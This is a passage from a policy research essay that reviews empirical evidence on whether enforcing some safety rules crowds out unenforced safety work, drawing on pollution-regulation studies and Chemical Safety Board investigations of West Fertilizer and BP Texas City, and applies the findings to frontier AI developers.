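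These studies all measure how a penalty affects the conduct it is meant to control, but crowding out concerns conduct that the penalty does not cover. Galeotti and colleagues come closer to testing that. Their research assistants rode buses and trams in Lyon, France, and noted which passengers validated a ticket. Inspectors happened to check tickets on some journeys but not others. After a passenger got off, an actor pretended to find a five-euro note on the pavement and asked whether the passenger had dropped it.

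Among the 708 passengers in the study, those who had just been inspected were 14% to 19% more likely to take money that was not theirs. The increase was similar for fare-dodgers and for people who had validated a ticket. It was larger with more inspectors, especially among those who had validated. Galeotti and colleagues suggest that a big inspection team makes people think cheating is common. They also cite work by Belot and Schröder, who found that monitoring employees' performance may make them less punctual.

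This is evidence that enforcement can worsen conduct elsewhere even when nothing competes for time or equipment. It is weaker evidence about firms, because pocketing five euros a few minutes after an inspection is very different from cancelling a year-long safety study, a decision several people would have to approve. Measurements of spillovers at inspected companies are more direct evidence about such decisions.

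### How well the model fits AI companies

A frontier developer may have plenty of money but be short of senior researchers and computing time. A researcher who can find a model's hidden abilities is useful for a legally required evaluation, for long-term alignment research and for improving the next product. All three may also need time on the same computers. A larger budget would not quickly relieve either shortage, so γ could be high even at a rich company.

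But the model has only two tasks, whereas a real developer can also take people from product work. A company might have 100 researchers, of whom 80 improve its models, 12 evaluate them for dangers and 8 do alignment research. Suppose a new law requires six more evaluators. If all six come from the 80 who improve models, alignment research loses nobody. If executives have limited safety to 20 people, the six must come from alignment research, which is left with two. The evaluators' skills are the same in both cases, so much of γ comes from how a company sets its budgets. Only the company's own figures on staff and computing time could show which case is closer to the truth.

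Enforced and unenforced safety work also overlap. A company that has to report incidents needs records of what its AI agents did, and alignment researchers can use those records to study why agents misbehave. Software that runs required tests can run other tests too. For these parts of the work, γ may well be negative, particularly once the record-keeping and testing systems are in place.

AI may weaken the competition for staff. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) argue in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a working paper from the Institute for Law and AI, that AI systems will increasingly do the work that regulation requires. These systems could evaluate models, write transparency reports, watch for incidents and notify regulators. Some developers already use AI to search their models for weaknesses. If software takes over the routine parts of a required evaluation, a company can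 keep more of its senior researchers on the other safety work they were already doing.

Some duties would remain expensive despite automation. An AI agent cannot guard a data centre, and some tests need people to interact with the model. If a law made a company wait six months before releasing a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), automation would not shorten the wait. The law professor Paul Ohm has argued that the cost of compliance will soon fall close to zero, but O'Keefe and Frazier expect the remaining costs to be larger than he does.

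Even if automating required tests saves staff time, it could crowd out alignment experiments, because an AI system that tests models all day uses computing time that alignment researchers may want. Whether that happens depends on how much computing the required work uses, and a written report needs far less than a long search for dangerous abilities.

O'Keefe and Frazier propose "automatability triggers" to limit the harm of regulating too early. Under such a trigger, a rule takes effect only when AI can do most of the work of complying with it. In their example, a law on exporting dangerous models would wait until an automated test could identify those models with error rates of at most 1%, for at most $10,000 per model. This would avoid the period when a new duty takes up the most expert time. But O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that the dangerous abilities might arrive before the automated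 test, and the law would then come too late.

Their list of work that AI could take over includes some alignment techniques and interpretability, the study of how models reach their decisions. Making this research cheaper would help only if a company wants to do it. In the two-task model, suppose automation cuts γ from 0.5 to 0.2 while *w*₁ is 6 and *w*₂ is 4. Unenforced effort rises from 1.33 to 2.92, which removes most of the crowding out. The firm still stops when another unit would cost it more than 4, although that unit is worth 10 to everyone else.

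## What studies of inspected firms have measured

Economists have measured spillovers from enforcement mostly in pollution control, because large American plants must report what they release. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory, which covers hundreds of chemicals and lists releases to air, water and land separately. Researchers can therefore check whether enforcement against one kind of pollution changed another kind at the same plant, or changed pollution at other plants with the same owner.

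Some of these studies find that enforcement made firms' other conduct worse, some find that it made it better, and a few find no difference. A rise in other pollution directly supports the crowding-out claim only if firms have withdrawn safety effort, for example by no longer treating their waste. Other pollution can also rise because a firm has moved a hazard, for example by sending waste into the river instead of up the chimney.

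### Hazards that moved

Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA sets limits on air pollutants, including particulates, the fine particles in dust and soot. When a monitor in a county records a pollutant above its limit, the state has to tighten its rules for plants there. In practice, regulators concentrate on the plants closest to that monitor. Gibson (2019), in *Regulation-Induced Pollution Substitution*, found that releases into water rose by 105% at regulated plants. Regulating an average plant also raised air pollution by 11% at the same firm's unregulated plants.

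One cause of the increase in water pollution may be wet scrubbers, which clean a chimney's exhaust by spraying it with water that the plant must then dispose of. The percentage changes in air and water pollution are hard to compare because plants release much more into the air. In an earlier draft, Gibson (2016), which used data from 1992 to 2014, regulated plants cut their air pollution by 38%, and the average plant released about six times as much into the air as into water. For a plant that used to release 6 tonnes into the air and 1 tonne into water, the percentage changes would mean 2.3 tonnes less in the air and about 1 tonne more in the water. Total releases would fall, although a tonne in a river may do more or less harm than a tonne in the air.

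The shift between plants also offset only part of the cut in emissions. In the draft, the average affected firm had 1.4 regulated plants, which together cut particulate emissions by 4,772 pounds a year. Its 21 unregulated plants in the same broad industry together added 2,740 pounds, offsetting 57% of the cut. That calculation used the draft's estimate of a 13% rise at the unregulated plants. With the published estimate of 11%, the offset would be about 49%.

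To rule out coincidence, Gibson repeated the test with plants in a failing county but more than eight kilometres from the failing monitor. These plants should have faced no extra pressure, and pollution at their owners' other plants did not rise noticeably.

Direct action against a single plant seems to have a similar effect. Since 1999 the EPA has labelled some serious breaches of the Clean Air Act "high priority", which brings extra scrutiny until the plant fixes them. In a 2017 conference draft, *High Priority Violations and Intra-firm Pollution Substitution*, Rijal and Khanna used data on 24,048 plants to study those that obeyed the rules while a sister plant (same owner, same industry) was in serious breach. They matched each with a similar plant that had no sister in breach. According to the main text, air pollution was about 35% higher at the plants with a sister in breach; the abstract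 gives 43%.

A simpler comparison within the same county gave 104%, so the direction of this result is more reliable than its size. The firms with an offending plant were also larger. Their law-abiding plants had about seven law-abiding sister plants on average, compared with three in the comparison group before matching. The increase was clearest at plants with no record of serious violations, at 44%, while plants with such a record showed no statistically clear increase. Firms may have moved pollution to where they expected the least attention, as the ranking claim would predict.

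The harm from shifting a hazard depends partly on where it goes. In Gibson's data, the counties that received the extra pollution had about a third as many people, on average, as the counties under tighter rules. In China, the new location may have made the shift more harmful. In *Intra-firm pollution leakage and redistribution of pollution exposure*, Jia, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied an energy-saving programme there using data from 2001 to 2010. They found that 27% of emissions of sulphur dioxide and coarse dust shifted from regulated plants to affiliated ones. The affiliated plants were in poorer rural areas with weaker medical services, so an even larger share of the health costs moved with the pollution.

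California has capped greenhouse gas emissions from large plants since 2013 and lets firms trade permits under the cap. Bartram and Hou studied 2,806 plants owned by 511 listed companies and found that only firms short of finance shifted emissions and production to other states, where they had similar plants with spare capacity. These firms cut emissions in California by 33% relative to their plants elsewhere. Their plants in other states emitted 29% more than plants of firms with no Californian operations.

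### Safety effort that firms withdrew

The best-measured case of firms withdrawing effort also comes from California's carbon cap. Lee and Kaul (2025), in *Robbing Peter to Pay Paul*, followed 1,100 large manufacturing facilities from 2010 to 2018 and compared those under the cap with similar ones in other states. Under a cap of average strictness, the capped facilities' releases of toxic chemicals rose by 33.6% relative to those of the facilities in other states.

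The cap affected toxic releases because treating toxic waste produces greenhouse gases. Treatment accounted for 15% of a facility's greenhouse gases on average in the sample, so the cap made it more expensive. Compared with other facilities, those under the cap generated slightly less toxic waste than before, but they treated less of it and released more. They did not send more of it out of state for treatment. In the two-task model, this means the tasks competed (γ was positive).

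Several details suggest that firms chose to let toxic releases rise. The effect was weaker for the more harmful chemicals and at facilities that the EPA had recently penalised over toxic releases. Releases also rose at smaller California facilities that the cap did not cover, mainly when the owner had another facility under the cap. A decision at head office would explain that pattern better than an engineering problem at one site. Existing permit limits on toxic air pollution still applied, and Lee and Kaul conclude that firms gave up work that went beyond what the law required. This is close to crowding out in the strict sense.

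Other research on the same cap is more favourable. Hernandez-Cortes and Meng estimate that it lowered particulates, nitrogen oxides and greenhouse gases by 3% to 9% a year. Toxic waste could still have risen, because a factory that burns less fuel produces less soot regardless of how it handles its chemicals. *California's GHG Cap-and-Trade Program and the Equity of Air Toxic Releases* (Sheriff 2024) is harder to reconcile with Lee and Kaul. It finds that people fared better in their exposure to toxic air pollution with the cap than they would have without it. Lee and Kaul counted pounds released, not exposure, and their increase was largest for the less harmful chemicals, so both results could be right. Still, the 33.6% estimate comes from a single state, and researchers disagree about the cap's effects there.

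A firm can also shift effort from one task to another without cutting its total effort. In 2002 the US government began publishing scores for some aspects of care in nursing homes. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that the published aspects then improved while the unpublished ones got worse. There was no sign that homes had reduced the resources they put into care, which suggests that they had moved staff time or attention from the unpublished aspects to the published ones. The pressure came largely from customers responding to the scores, not from fines.

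A companion paper, Lu's *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, used inspections of 5,434 homes between January and September 2002. The scores appeared in six pilot states before the rest of the country, which gave Lu a comparison group. Non-profit homes shifted effort from unpublished to published aspects of care as much as commercial homes did. Lu warns against assuming that residents were worse off overall, because the published aspects may have mattered most to their health.

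The effect was much smaller in the broadest test of whether two sets of rules compete. *Analysis of Firm Compliance with Multiple Environmental Regulations* (Liu, 2012) covered 5,849 American facilities from 2001 to 2010, all subject to both air-pollution and hazardous-waste rules. On average, they complied with the air rules for 10.67 months a year. Each additional hazardous-waste inspection was associated with 0.05 fewer months of compliance with the air rules the following year, or about a day and a half. Larger hazardous-waste penalties were also associated with slightly less compliance.

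There is good reason to doubt that the waste inspections caused this. Each additional air inspection was also associated with 0.03 fewer months of compliance with the air rules. Liu suggests that regulators may inspect the worst plants more often, or that a plant relaxes after an inspection because it doesn't expect another soon. In the first case, badly run plants will tend to have both more waste inspections and more air violations, even if neither causes the other. Comparing each plant only with its own past would reduce this problem, but Liu's main estimates also compare different plants. About 54% of the plants complied in every month of the ten years and 25% complied in none, so much of the variation in compliance is between plants.

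### Enforcement that improved other conduct

The clearest favourable spillover comes from the paper industry. Shimshack and Ward (2008), in *Enforcement and over-compliance*, examined monthly records from 251 mills in 28 states between 1990 and 2004, with 1997 missing. Most mills polluted far less than the law allowed. On average, the mills released less than 40% of the permitted amount of oxygen-consuming waste and about 30% of the permitted suspended solids, and only about 1% broke a limit in a typical month. States issued 39 relevant fines, averaging $32,700. When a state fined one mill, others in that state cut their pollution, including many that were already well below their limits.

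Shimshack and Ward give two reasons why a mill might do this. First, its pollution varies with the weather and the health of the microbes that break down its waste, so a cautious manager keeps a margin below the limit and widens it when a fine seems more likely. Second, the same treatment removes both pollutants, so a mill worried about exceeding the limit on one will also reduce the other, and the data support this.

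The paper mills' extra pollution cuts count as unenforced safety work, but the mills made them partly to reduce their risk of a fine for the same pollution or for other pollution from the same process. Studying rare faults doesn't reduce a chemical company's risk of a fine for bad valves, so the paper mills are weak evidence that valve fines would lead to more fault studies.

Liu's other study, of facilities in Michigan, found that air inspections improved compliance with hazardous-waste rules. This is the opposite sign to the national result, and Liu suggests that differences between the two programmes, their technology and the places studied may explain the contrast. The national study measured the effect of waste inspections on air compliance instead, but in the two-task model this should not change the sign, because competing tasks raise each other's costs. So either Michigan is unusual,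 or something other than shared costs, such as the way inspectors choose plants, explains at least one of the results.

Some evidence from nursing homes is also favourable. Werner, Konetzka and Kruse (2009), in *Impact of public reporting on unreported quality of care*, studied the same published scores as Lu, but looked at patients who needed care after an illness or operation. Across 13,683 facilities, both reported and unreported care improved overall between 1999 and 2005, but unreported care got worse in low-ranking facilities while it improved in high-ranking ones. The results may differ from Lu's partly because the longer period gave homes time to build systems that improved all kinds of care. The weaker homes may have had fewer resources to build them, much like the firms short of finance in California.

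*Enforcement spillovers* (Evans, Gilpatric and Shimshack, 2018) studied manufacturers subject to the Clean Water Act. According to a summary by Shimshack and colleagues, penalties improved conduct at other facilities under the same regulator but worsened it at facilities in the same industry under a different regulator. Shimshack and colleagues attribute the harmful effect to competition. For example, if a penalty makes one factory's goods more expensive, a rival in another state may win its customers, produce more and pollute more.

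A regulator can sometimes use common ownership to target inspections better. Texas scores each plant on its own record and on its owner's, so a violation at one plant can bring inspectors to the owner's others. In *Dynamic Regulation with Firm Linkages*, Leisten and Vreugdenhil (2026) used data on 7,379 plants, including petrol stations and dry cleaners, to simulate a larger inspection budget. In the simulation, for firms with several plants, targeting the extra inspections by the owner's record reduced the social cost of pollution, as the regulator weighs it, by 76.2% compared with untargeted inspections, while targeting them by each plant's own record reduced it by 55.3%.

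Most of the benefit came from owners taking more care everywhere because a violation at any plant would cost them more. Leisten and Vreugdenhil also argue that Texas firms did not shift violations between plants much. These results come from simulations based on a model of firm behavior, not from a trial, but they suggest that the shifting Gibson found is not inevitable.

### Why the results differ

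A carbon rule's effect on other pollution depends largely on the cheapest way to comply. Pham and Roach (2024), in *Spillover benefits of carbon dioxide cap and trade*, found that a regional carbon cap reduced toxic releases from coal-fired power plants by 78% and releases of metals such as lead and mercury by 54%. Burning less coal reduces both carbon and mercury emissions. The Californian factories could cut carbon emissions by treating less waste, so a similar law had the opposite side effect.

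The method of measurement also matters. Gibson reports that Michael Greenstone's 2003 study of iron and steel plants found no evidence that air regulation raised other releases, and that Gamper-Rabindran's 2009 study of chemical manufacturers found no increase either. Both studies measured yearly changes in pollution instead of its level, and both counted every plant in a failing county as regulated.

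Averaging yearly changes across a county's plants can hide a large effect. In an invented example, a plant releases 100 tonnes a year until a new rule makes it cut to 60 tonnes, where it stays. Its releases are now 40 tonnes a year lower, but its yearly changes over the first five years under the rule are −40, 0, 0, 0 and 0, an average of −8 tonnes. If regulators had put pressure on only one in five plants in the county and the others had done nothing, the county average would be −1.6 tonnes.

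When Gibson used methods like these on the newer data, the estimated cut in air pollution was about 1% to 8% instead of 38%. Methods that barely detect a rule's direct effect are unlikely to detect its side effects, so the null results are weak evidence against Gibson's findings.

Spillovers can also distort the comparison group. If a regulated firm moves production to an unregulated plant, and a researcher uses that plant for comparison, the rule will look more effective than it was. A study of crowding out could instead understate the effect. If chemical companies facing a valve crackdown hire safety engineers away from companies outside it, fault studies might shrink in both groups, and comparing the groups would miss part of the decline.

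### What carries over to catastrophic risk

Even where these studies find a clear negative spillover, it mostly falls on conduct that some authority was already watching.

| Study | Target of the pressure | Other conduct measured | Who could act on the other conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibson | Particulates near a failing monitor | Releases into water | Water regulators, for some of the chemicals |
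| Rijal and Khanna | Serious air violations at one plant | Air pollution at sister plants | Air regulators |
| Lee and Kaul | Greenhouse gases | Toxic releases | Regulators, if a plant exceeded its permit |
| Liu (national study) | Hazardous waste | Compliance with air rules | Air regulators |
| Lu | Published aspects of care | Unpublished aspects of care | Inspectors, who could cite a home for poor care |
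| Shimshack and Ward | Violations at other mills | Pollution below the legal limit | Nobody, unless a mill exceeded the limit |

The effect could be larger for work that no agency can penalise. Lee and Kaul found that firms withdrew less effort where the EPA had recently fined them, so the threat of punishment seems to have stopped some of them from cutting back more. But toxic releases mainly hurt a factory's neighbours, while an explosion would also destroy the factory. A company therefore has a private reason to keep the fault study that doesn't apply to treating waste.

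Toxic releases rose less for the more harmful chemicals. This is somewhat reassuring, since firms may protect people from the worst dangers first. But regulators also watch those chemicals more closely, so the firms may have been responding to the regulator rather than the danger. If so, a severe hazard with no regulator would get no special protection.

The rarity of catastrophes is a bigger obstacle. Pollution happens every day, so a 10% change soon shows up in the records. Suppose crowding out doubled a plant's yearly chance of a catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 23,500 plant-years of data with the extra enforcement and as many without it. Twelve AI companies, each counted as one plant, would take almost 4,000 years to supply that total of 47,000. Liu's panel has 52,641 plant-years, which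 would barely be enough even if half of them had involved extra enforcement.

Researchers could study precautions instead of catastrophes. Most violations in the Texas data were lapses in procedure, such as storing toxic waste incorrectly, and many caused no recorded harm. Leisten and Vreugdenhil explain that the regulator penalises them because they could lead to something much worse. These lapses are common enough that researchers could test whether they increase when inspectors turn to another problem. The method would work less well for long-term alignment research, where hours are easy to count but it is much harder to tell whether the work reduced any risk.

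The sizes of the measured effects do not carry over to AI companies. Gibson's 105% reflects how plants dispose of their waste, and Lee and Kaul's 33.6% depends on how much carbon waste treatment emits. A company that tests AI models has no equivalent of either. Its tasks would compete for staff, computing time and management attention, none of which these studies measured directly. The results for firms short of finance and for low-ranking nursing homes are more relevant. They suggest that firms with little to spare are the most likely to let other work suffer, and a frontier developer may have few senior researchers to spare.

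The findings on competition may also apply. If one country penalises a developer and its customers move to a rival that no regulator supervises, overall risk could rise even if the penalised developer cut none of its own safety work. Counting research hours at that developer would not reveal that the hazard had moved to the rival.

Much of the evidence on disasters too rare to study statistically comes from investigations of single cases, such as explosions at chemical plants. These investigations have no comparison group.

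## Industrial disasters outside the inspector's rules

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board is a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but has no enforcement authority (The Texas Tribune, 2016). Its reports describe what both regulators and the company had done at a site, so they can help explain why a precaution was missing.

If firms neglect hazards that nobody polices, investigators should find that even a site that took care over policed hazards lacked cheap precautions against the others. If enforcement crowds out other safety work, those precautions should have got worse after inspectors pressed the firm about something else. It is also possible that nobody at the firm knew about the danger, which can be hard to tell from neglect because a firm that expects no penalty has less reason to look for dangers.

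### West Fertilizer, 2013

The West Fertilizer Company sold fertiliser to farmers in West, Texas, a town of about 2,800 people. One evening in April 2013 its wooden fertiliser building caught fire. The building held ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser that can detonate if a fire heats and contaminates it. About 20 minutes after the first emergency call, some 30 tons of it exploded. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016), the explosion killed 12 emergency responders and three members of the public, injured more than 260 people and damaged more than 150 buildings outside the site.

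Regulators already knew the company, mainly because it also sold ammonia, a chemical that forms a toxic gas if it leaks from the pressurized tanks where the company kept it. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) last inspected the site in 1985 and cited the company for violations concerning ammonia, respiratory protection and record-keeping. In 2006 the Texas environmental regulator cited the company for having no air permit for ammonia, and the EPA cited it for failing to refile its risk management plan after a change of owner.

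The owners responded promptly by hiring an insurance company to write a full plan for the ammonia, with leak scenarios and step-by-step emergency procedures. They also set up maintenance and inspection programmes to prevent leaks. The 2011 version of the plan listed toxic releases, equipment failure and earthquakes among the major hazards, but not fire or explosion. It did not cover the ammonium nitrate, because the EPA's rule did not require that.

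| | Ammonia | Ammonium nitrate |
|---|---|---|
| Amount on site in April 2013 | 17 tons | 40 to 60 tons in the building and 100 tons in a railcar |
| EPA risk-planning rule | Covered | Not on the list |
| OSHA process-safety rule | On the list, but the company was exempt as a retailer | Not on the list |
| OSHA storage rules | Covered | Covered, but few in the industry knew it |
| Citations before the explosion | OSHA in 1985, Texas and the EPA in 2006 | None that the Board found |

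OSHA's process-safety rule, in force since 1992, makes companies analyse what could go wrong wherever they handle enough of a listed chemical. OSHA selected unstable chemicals for the list from those the National Fire Protection Association rated 3 or 4 on a scale of 0 to 4. Ammonium nitrate was rated 3, yet OSHA left it off. The agency considered adding it in the late 1990s but gave up because of "resource constraints and other priorities".

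The EPA drew up a separate list for its own rule in 1994. It put off a decision on unstable chemicals because it lacked an adequate technical basis for judging the harm they could do off site. It listed high explosives, a category that did not include fertiliser, but agreed to remove them after their manufacturers sued.

Even if OSHA's rule had listed ammonium nitrate, the company would still have been exempt as a retailer. At the time, OSHA counted any business that earned more than half its income from direct sales to end users as a retailer, so a company could sell chemicals to farmers by the ton and still be exempt. OSHA tried to narrow the exemption in 2015.

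One OSHA rule did apply to the ammonium nitrate. It covered any site storing more than 1,000 pounds and prohibited untreated wooden bins like the company's. But it was titled "Explosives and Blasting Agents", so fertiliser dealers had little reason to read it. In 1997 their trade association wrongly told the EPA that the rule did not apply to them. The Board found 19 inspections between 1974 and 1999 that led to citations under the rule, about half of them at explosives firms and other businesses with no link to farming. It found no such inspections between 1999 and the explosion at West. After the explosion, OSHA cited the company for nine serious violations of the rule, and the company agreed to pay penalties without admitting guilt.

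Two other agencies could also have acted. The Department of Homeland Security required sites like this one to report 2,000 pounds or more of ammonium nitrate. The company had up to 60 times that amount and never reported it, so the department did not know it was there. The EPA could probably have used its general duty clause. The enforcement gap at West therefore existed partly because ammonium nitrate was missing from two lists and partly because regulators did not use powers they already had.

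The company's dealings with its insurer give some support to the ranking claim. Triangle Insurance inspected the site every year from 2006 to 2009. In 2007 it made ten recommendations, including one about a corroded 440-volt wire, and two months later the company had dealt with three. In 2009 Triangle's inspector reported knowing of no safety meeting at the company since 2006. Triangle declined to renew the policy, and the company found another insurer, which does not appear to have inspected the site.

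The owners quickly fixed what regulators cited but left undone much of what the insurer recommended. The comparison is imperfect, because refiling a plan may be cheaper than rewiring a building. When the Board reported in January 2016, investigators had still not determined whether faulty wiring, a short circuit in a golf cart or arson had started the fire.

The lack of emergency planning is better evidence of neglect. The fire department had no plan for a fire at the site, and its volunteers probably did not know that the fertiliser could detonate. The Board concluded that an immediate evacuation would probably have saved lives. A plan telling firefighters and neighbours to leave would have cost very little, but the company shares the blame for not having one with the fire department and local emergency planners.

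The company also had little money at stake compared with the harm it could do. It carried $1 million of liability insurance, and the explosion caused about $230 million in insurance-related losses. The company then filed for bankruptcy, as a firm in Shavell's model might. Texas required $1.5 million of insurance for amusement rides but set no minimum for fertiliser stores.

Ignorance also contributed. The staff knew little about OSHA's storage rule for ammonium nitrate, and the safety consultants who visited the site never mentioned it in their final reports. But the danger was publicly known. Ammonium nitrate explosions at Oppau in Germany in 1921 and at Texas City in 1947 had each killed more than 500 people, and the company might have learned about them if it had had more to lose from an explosion.

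There is little sign that pressure over ammonia crowded out work on ammonium nitrate. Crowding out would have weakened the company's precautions against an explosion after 2006, but the company had hardly any such work to displace. The wooden building dated from 1961, and Triangle found no structured safety programme of any kind in 2009.

The Board suggests that stricter rules on ammonia might even have helped. OSHA's process-safety rule would have required the company to consider what stood near its ammonia tanks. The company might then have noticed the danger from the fertiliser building, which would have been a positive spillover. However, the EPA's rule already required a review of the ammonia hazards, and that review overlooked fire and explosion, so another review might well have missed them too.

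### Chemicals on no list

The Board had warned about this kind of gap a decade before West. It began studying reactive chemicals after a 1998 runaway reaction at a dye factory in Paterson, New Jersey. In a runaway reaction, chemicals react or break down so fast that the temperature rises faster and faster. The pressure can then burst a tank or cause an explosion, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Two-Year Staff Investigation Points to Gaps in OSHA and Industry Standards*.

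The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002) found 167 serious incidents in the United States between January 1980 and June 2001. Forty-eight of them killed a total of 108 people. More than half of the 167 involved chemicals that neither OSHA's nor the EPA's process-safety rules covered.

A list of dangerous chemicals misses many of these hazards because the danger often comes from combining chemicals. In 1995 workers at Napp Technologies in New Jersey were blending aluminium powder and sodium hydrosulfite, both of which react with water. Water got into the blender, and the explosion and fire killed five employees. The fire association rated aluminium powder 1 and sodium hydrosulfite 2, so neither was on OSHA's list. Yet the company that had ordered the mixture rated the finished product 3 on a data sheet.

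Adding more chemicals to the list would not solve this problem. The ratings OSHA used covered 325 chemicals, which can form 52,650 different pairs, and whether a pair is dangerous may also depend on the temperature, the quantity and any impurities. Even a single chemical may be safe in one place and dangerous in another. At an Arkansas warehouse in 1997, sacks of a pesticide that had no rating stood too close to a hot pipe. The pesticide probably decomposed and gave off flammable vapour, and the explosion killed three firefighters.

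A list of chemicals is easy for both companies and inspectors to check. The Board recommended that OSHA also cover dangerous combinations and conditions, using objective criteria such as the amount of heat a reaction releases. Companies would then have to analyse each process, and inspectors would need to know enough chemistry to judge those analyses.

Regulators were slow to act on this advice. A year after the study, the Board renewed its call for regulation and published details of all 167 incidents, according to EHS Today's *Reactive Hazards*. In 2013, after the explosion at West, OSHA asked for public comment on changing its rules, and the EPA did the same in 2014. By January 2016 neither agency had extended its process-safety rule to cover reactive hazards more fully, and the Board classed both responses as unacceptable. By then OSHA had told its inspectors how to apply the old storage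 rule to fertiliser dealers, but the guidance provided no money for more inspections.

More than half the incidents fell outside the rules, which measures how much the lists leave out but does not show that firms take less care with unlisted chemicals. Comparing care would require knowing how many sites use each kind. In an invented example, 900 sites handle only unlisted chemicals and have 90 incidents, while 100 sites handle listed ones and have 77. Unlisted chemicals then account for 54% of the incidents, but the sites with listed chemicals have nearly eight times as many incidents per site. The figure is also weak evidence of how firms responded to the lists, because OSHA's rule took effect in 1992 and the EPA's came later, so neither rule existed for more than half the period.

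Firms could often have learned easily of the hazards behind these incidents but did not, which looks more like neglect than unavoidable ignorance. Over 90% of the incidents involved hazards already described in published literature. Software for identifying dangerous combinations was also available, but the companies the Board surveyed did not generally use it. Among incidents with some information on causes, more than 60% involved poor methods for identifying or evaluating hazards. This evidence is thin, though, because only a fifth of the 167 incidents had any such information.

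If enforcement crowded out other safety work, companies that handled both listed and unlisted chemicals would have become less careful with the unlisted ones after 1992. The Board's data could not be used to test this, because existing records were too poor to reveal trends. OSHA's database contained 70% of the incidents but did not label any of them as reactive.

### BP Texas City, 2005

BP's refinery in Texas City was subject to a safety rule, and an agency existed to enforce it. In March 2005, workers restarting part of the refinery overfilled a tower. Flammable liquid poured out of a vent stack, formed a vapour cloud and ignited (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, *Refinery Explosion and Fire*, 2007). The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. The Board called it the worst industrial accident in the United States since 1990.

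OSHA's process-safety rule had applied to refineries like this one for nearly 13 years, but the agency lacked the capacity to enforce it adequately. In that time OSHA made one planned process-safety inspection there, in 1998, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*, even though the refinery had a history of fatal accidents. OSHA also visited after accidents and complaints, but the Arizona Daily Star reported that these visits were usually shorter and narrower.

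BP judged the refinery's safety largely by its record on personal safety, meaning how many people were hurt in accidents such as slips, falls and vehicle crashes. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases from the plant itself. Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the Board, said BP often assessed risks at its refineries but concentrated on personal safety (Claims Journal, 2007). The Board found that most attention went to the injury rate while the process-safety programme had serious deficiencies (ICIS, *BP Texas City explosion may lead to major changes in process safety*, 2007).

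An injury rate can improve while the risk of an explosion grows, because the two depend on different precautions. Suppose a refinery cuts its yearly injuries from 40 to 20 with better boots and stricter driving rules. In the same year it postpones maintenance, which raises the chance of a major explosion from 1% to 2%. The refinery still has a 98% chance of getting through the year without an explosion, in which case its records will show only the drop in injuries. A manager whose bonus depended on the injury rate would be paid more even though the risk of an explosion had doubled.

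The danger at Texas City was largely known before the explosion. A 2002 study had warned of a major incident, and the Board found that process safety got worse in 2004. A statement of key risks for 2005 included the words "Texas City kills someone". The refinery had had 23 deaths in the 30 years before the explosion. Senior executives may have known less than the refinery's managers. Merritt said that the executives and BP's board either did not receive process-safety audits and risk information or failed to respond to them.

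BP could afford to pay for the Deepwater Horizon spill a few years later, so a shortage of assets cannot explain its neglect either, though it might explain the neglect at West.

The case for crowding out is stronger here than at West, because OSHA concentrated its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates. A refinery that lowered its injury rate could therefore expect fewer inspections, but better process safety would have done little to reduce them. Similarly, in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, a builder neglects quality if the owner pays only for punctuality.

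But budget cuts and mergers could also explain the decline in process safety. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board describes large budget cuts in 1999 and 2000 and more in 2005, as well as the effects of BP's mergers. According to a Board statement, it later urged OSHA to make companies assess how such changes affect safety. Budget cuts could have weakened maintenance even if nobody had counted injuries. Showing crowding out would require evidence that OSHA's priorities had led BP to move people or money from process safety to injury prevention.

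Evidence of displacement inside OSHA is more direct. The Board concluded, as quoted in the Arizona Daily Star, that the agency's focus on high injury rates had led to "reduced attention to preventing less frequent, but catastrophic, process safety incidents". An agency with a fixed number of inspectors must choose between tasks, just as a firm with a fixed number of engineers must. Injuries are frequent and easy to count, so they can take up inspectors' time as they take up managers' attention.

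### The problem of choosing cases by their outcome

Cases chosen because they ended in disaster cannot show how often firms manage hazards that no agency polices well. Investigators went to West and Texas City because people had died there, and they had no reason to visit a fertiliser dealer that had replaced its wooden bins with concrete without an inspector asking it to. Even if 95% of fertiliser dealers took excellent care, the Board might have investigated only dealers that did not.

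Assuming that sites without a disaster are well run would be just as wrong, because disasters are so rare that even a few dozen badly run sites may go ten years without one.

The Board partly avoided this problem in Texas by examining every site that sold fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate and stored more than five tons. There were 40 in October 2015, of which 33 were within a quarter of a mile of a home, 19 were within half a mile of a school, hospital or nursing home, and only nine were in places with a fire code. These figures do not depend on which site exploded, so they are good evidence that many people lived with a similar danger. They are weaker evidence that the companies were negligent, because a well-run site can be near a school. At West, open fields surrounded the site when the company started in 1962, and the town later grew towards it.

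The Board also visited companies with programmes for managing reactive hazards as part of its study of reactive chemicals. The visits show that some firms do such work even where the rules have gaps, but not how many, because the Board picked the companies for having a programme.

A single disaster can still disprove the general claim that owners will guard against explosions to protect their own property. The owners of West Fertilizer had property to protect but did not guard against an explosion.

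The owners of the West plant kept both ammonia and ammonium nitrate on the site, but had a detailed plan only for ammonia, which regulators had asked about. A generally careless company would probably have neglected both, so this contrast is better evidence for ranking than the explosion alone. It is still not conclusive, because ammonia leaks were also the only danger from the site that the townspeople knew about.

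Researchers can also learn from investigations which precautions to look for at ordinary sites, such as fire-resistant bins, sprinklers and an evacuation plan at a fertiliser store. The Board proposed a regional programme of OSHA inspections that would collect information on storage practices. If OSHA chose the sites at random, the first round would show how many dealers had taken these precautions before an inspector came. If OSHA repeated the checks after a crackdown on ammonia, at dealers inside and outside the area it covered, researchers could test whether the crackdown had made dealers less careful with ammonium nitrate.

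## Which frontier AI risks an agency can penalise

The fertiliser store at West escaped two safety rules because its chemical was missing from both lists. Until recently, there was no comparable list for frontier AI developers. California's SB 53, the first state law to address catastrophic risk from AI, took effect on 1 January 2026. On 2 August the European Commission gained the power to fine companies that break the EU's rules on general-purpose models. Developers must also obey older laws on privacy, consumer protection, exports and competition, some of which affect safety work by accident.

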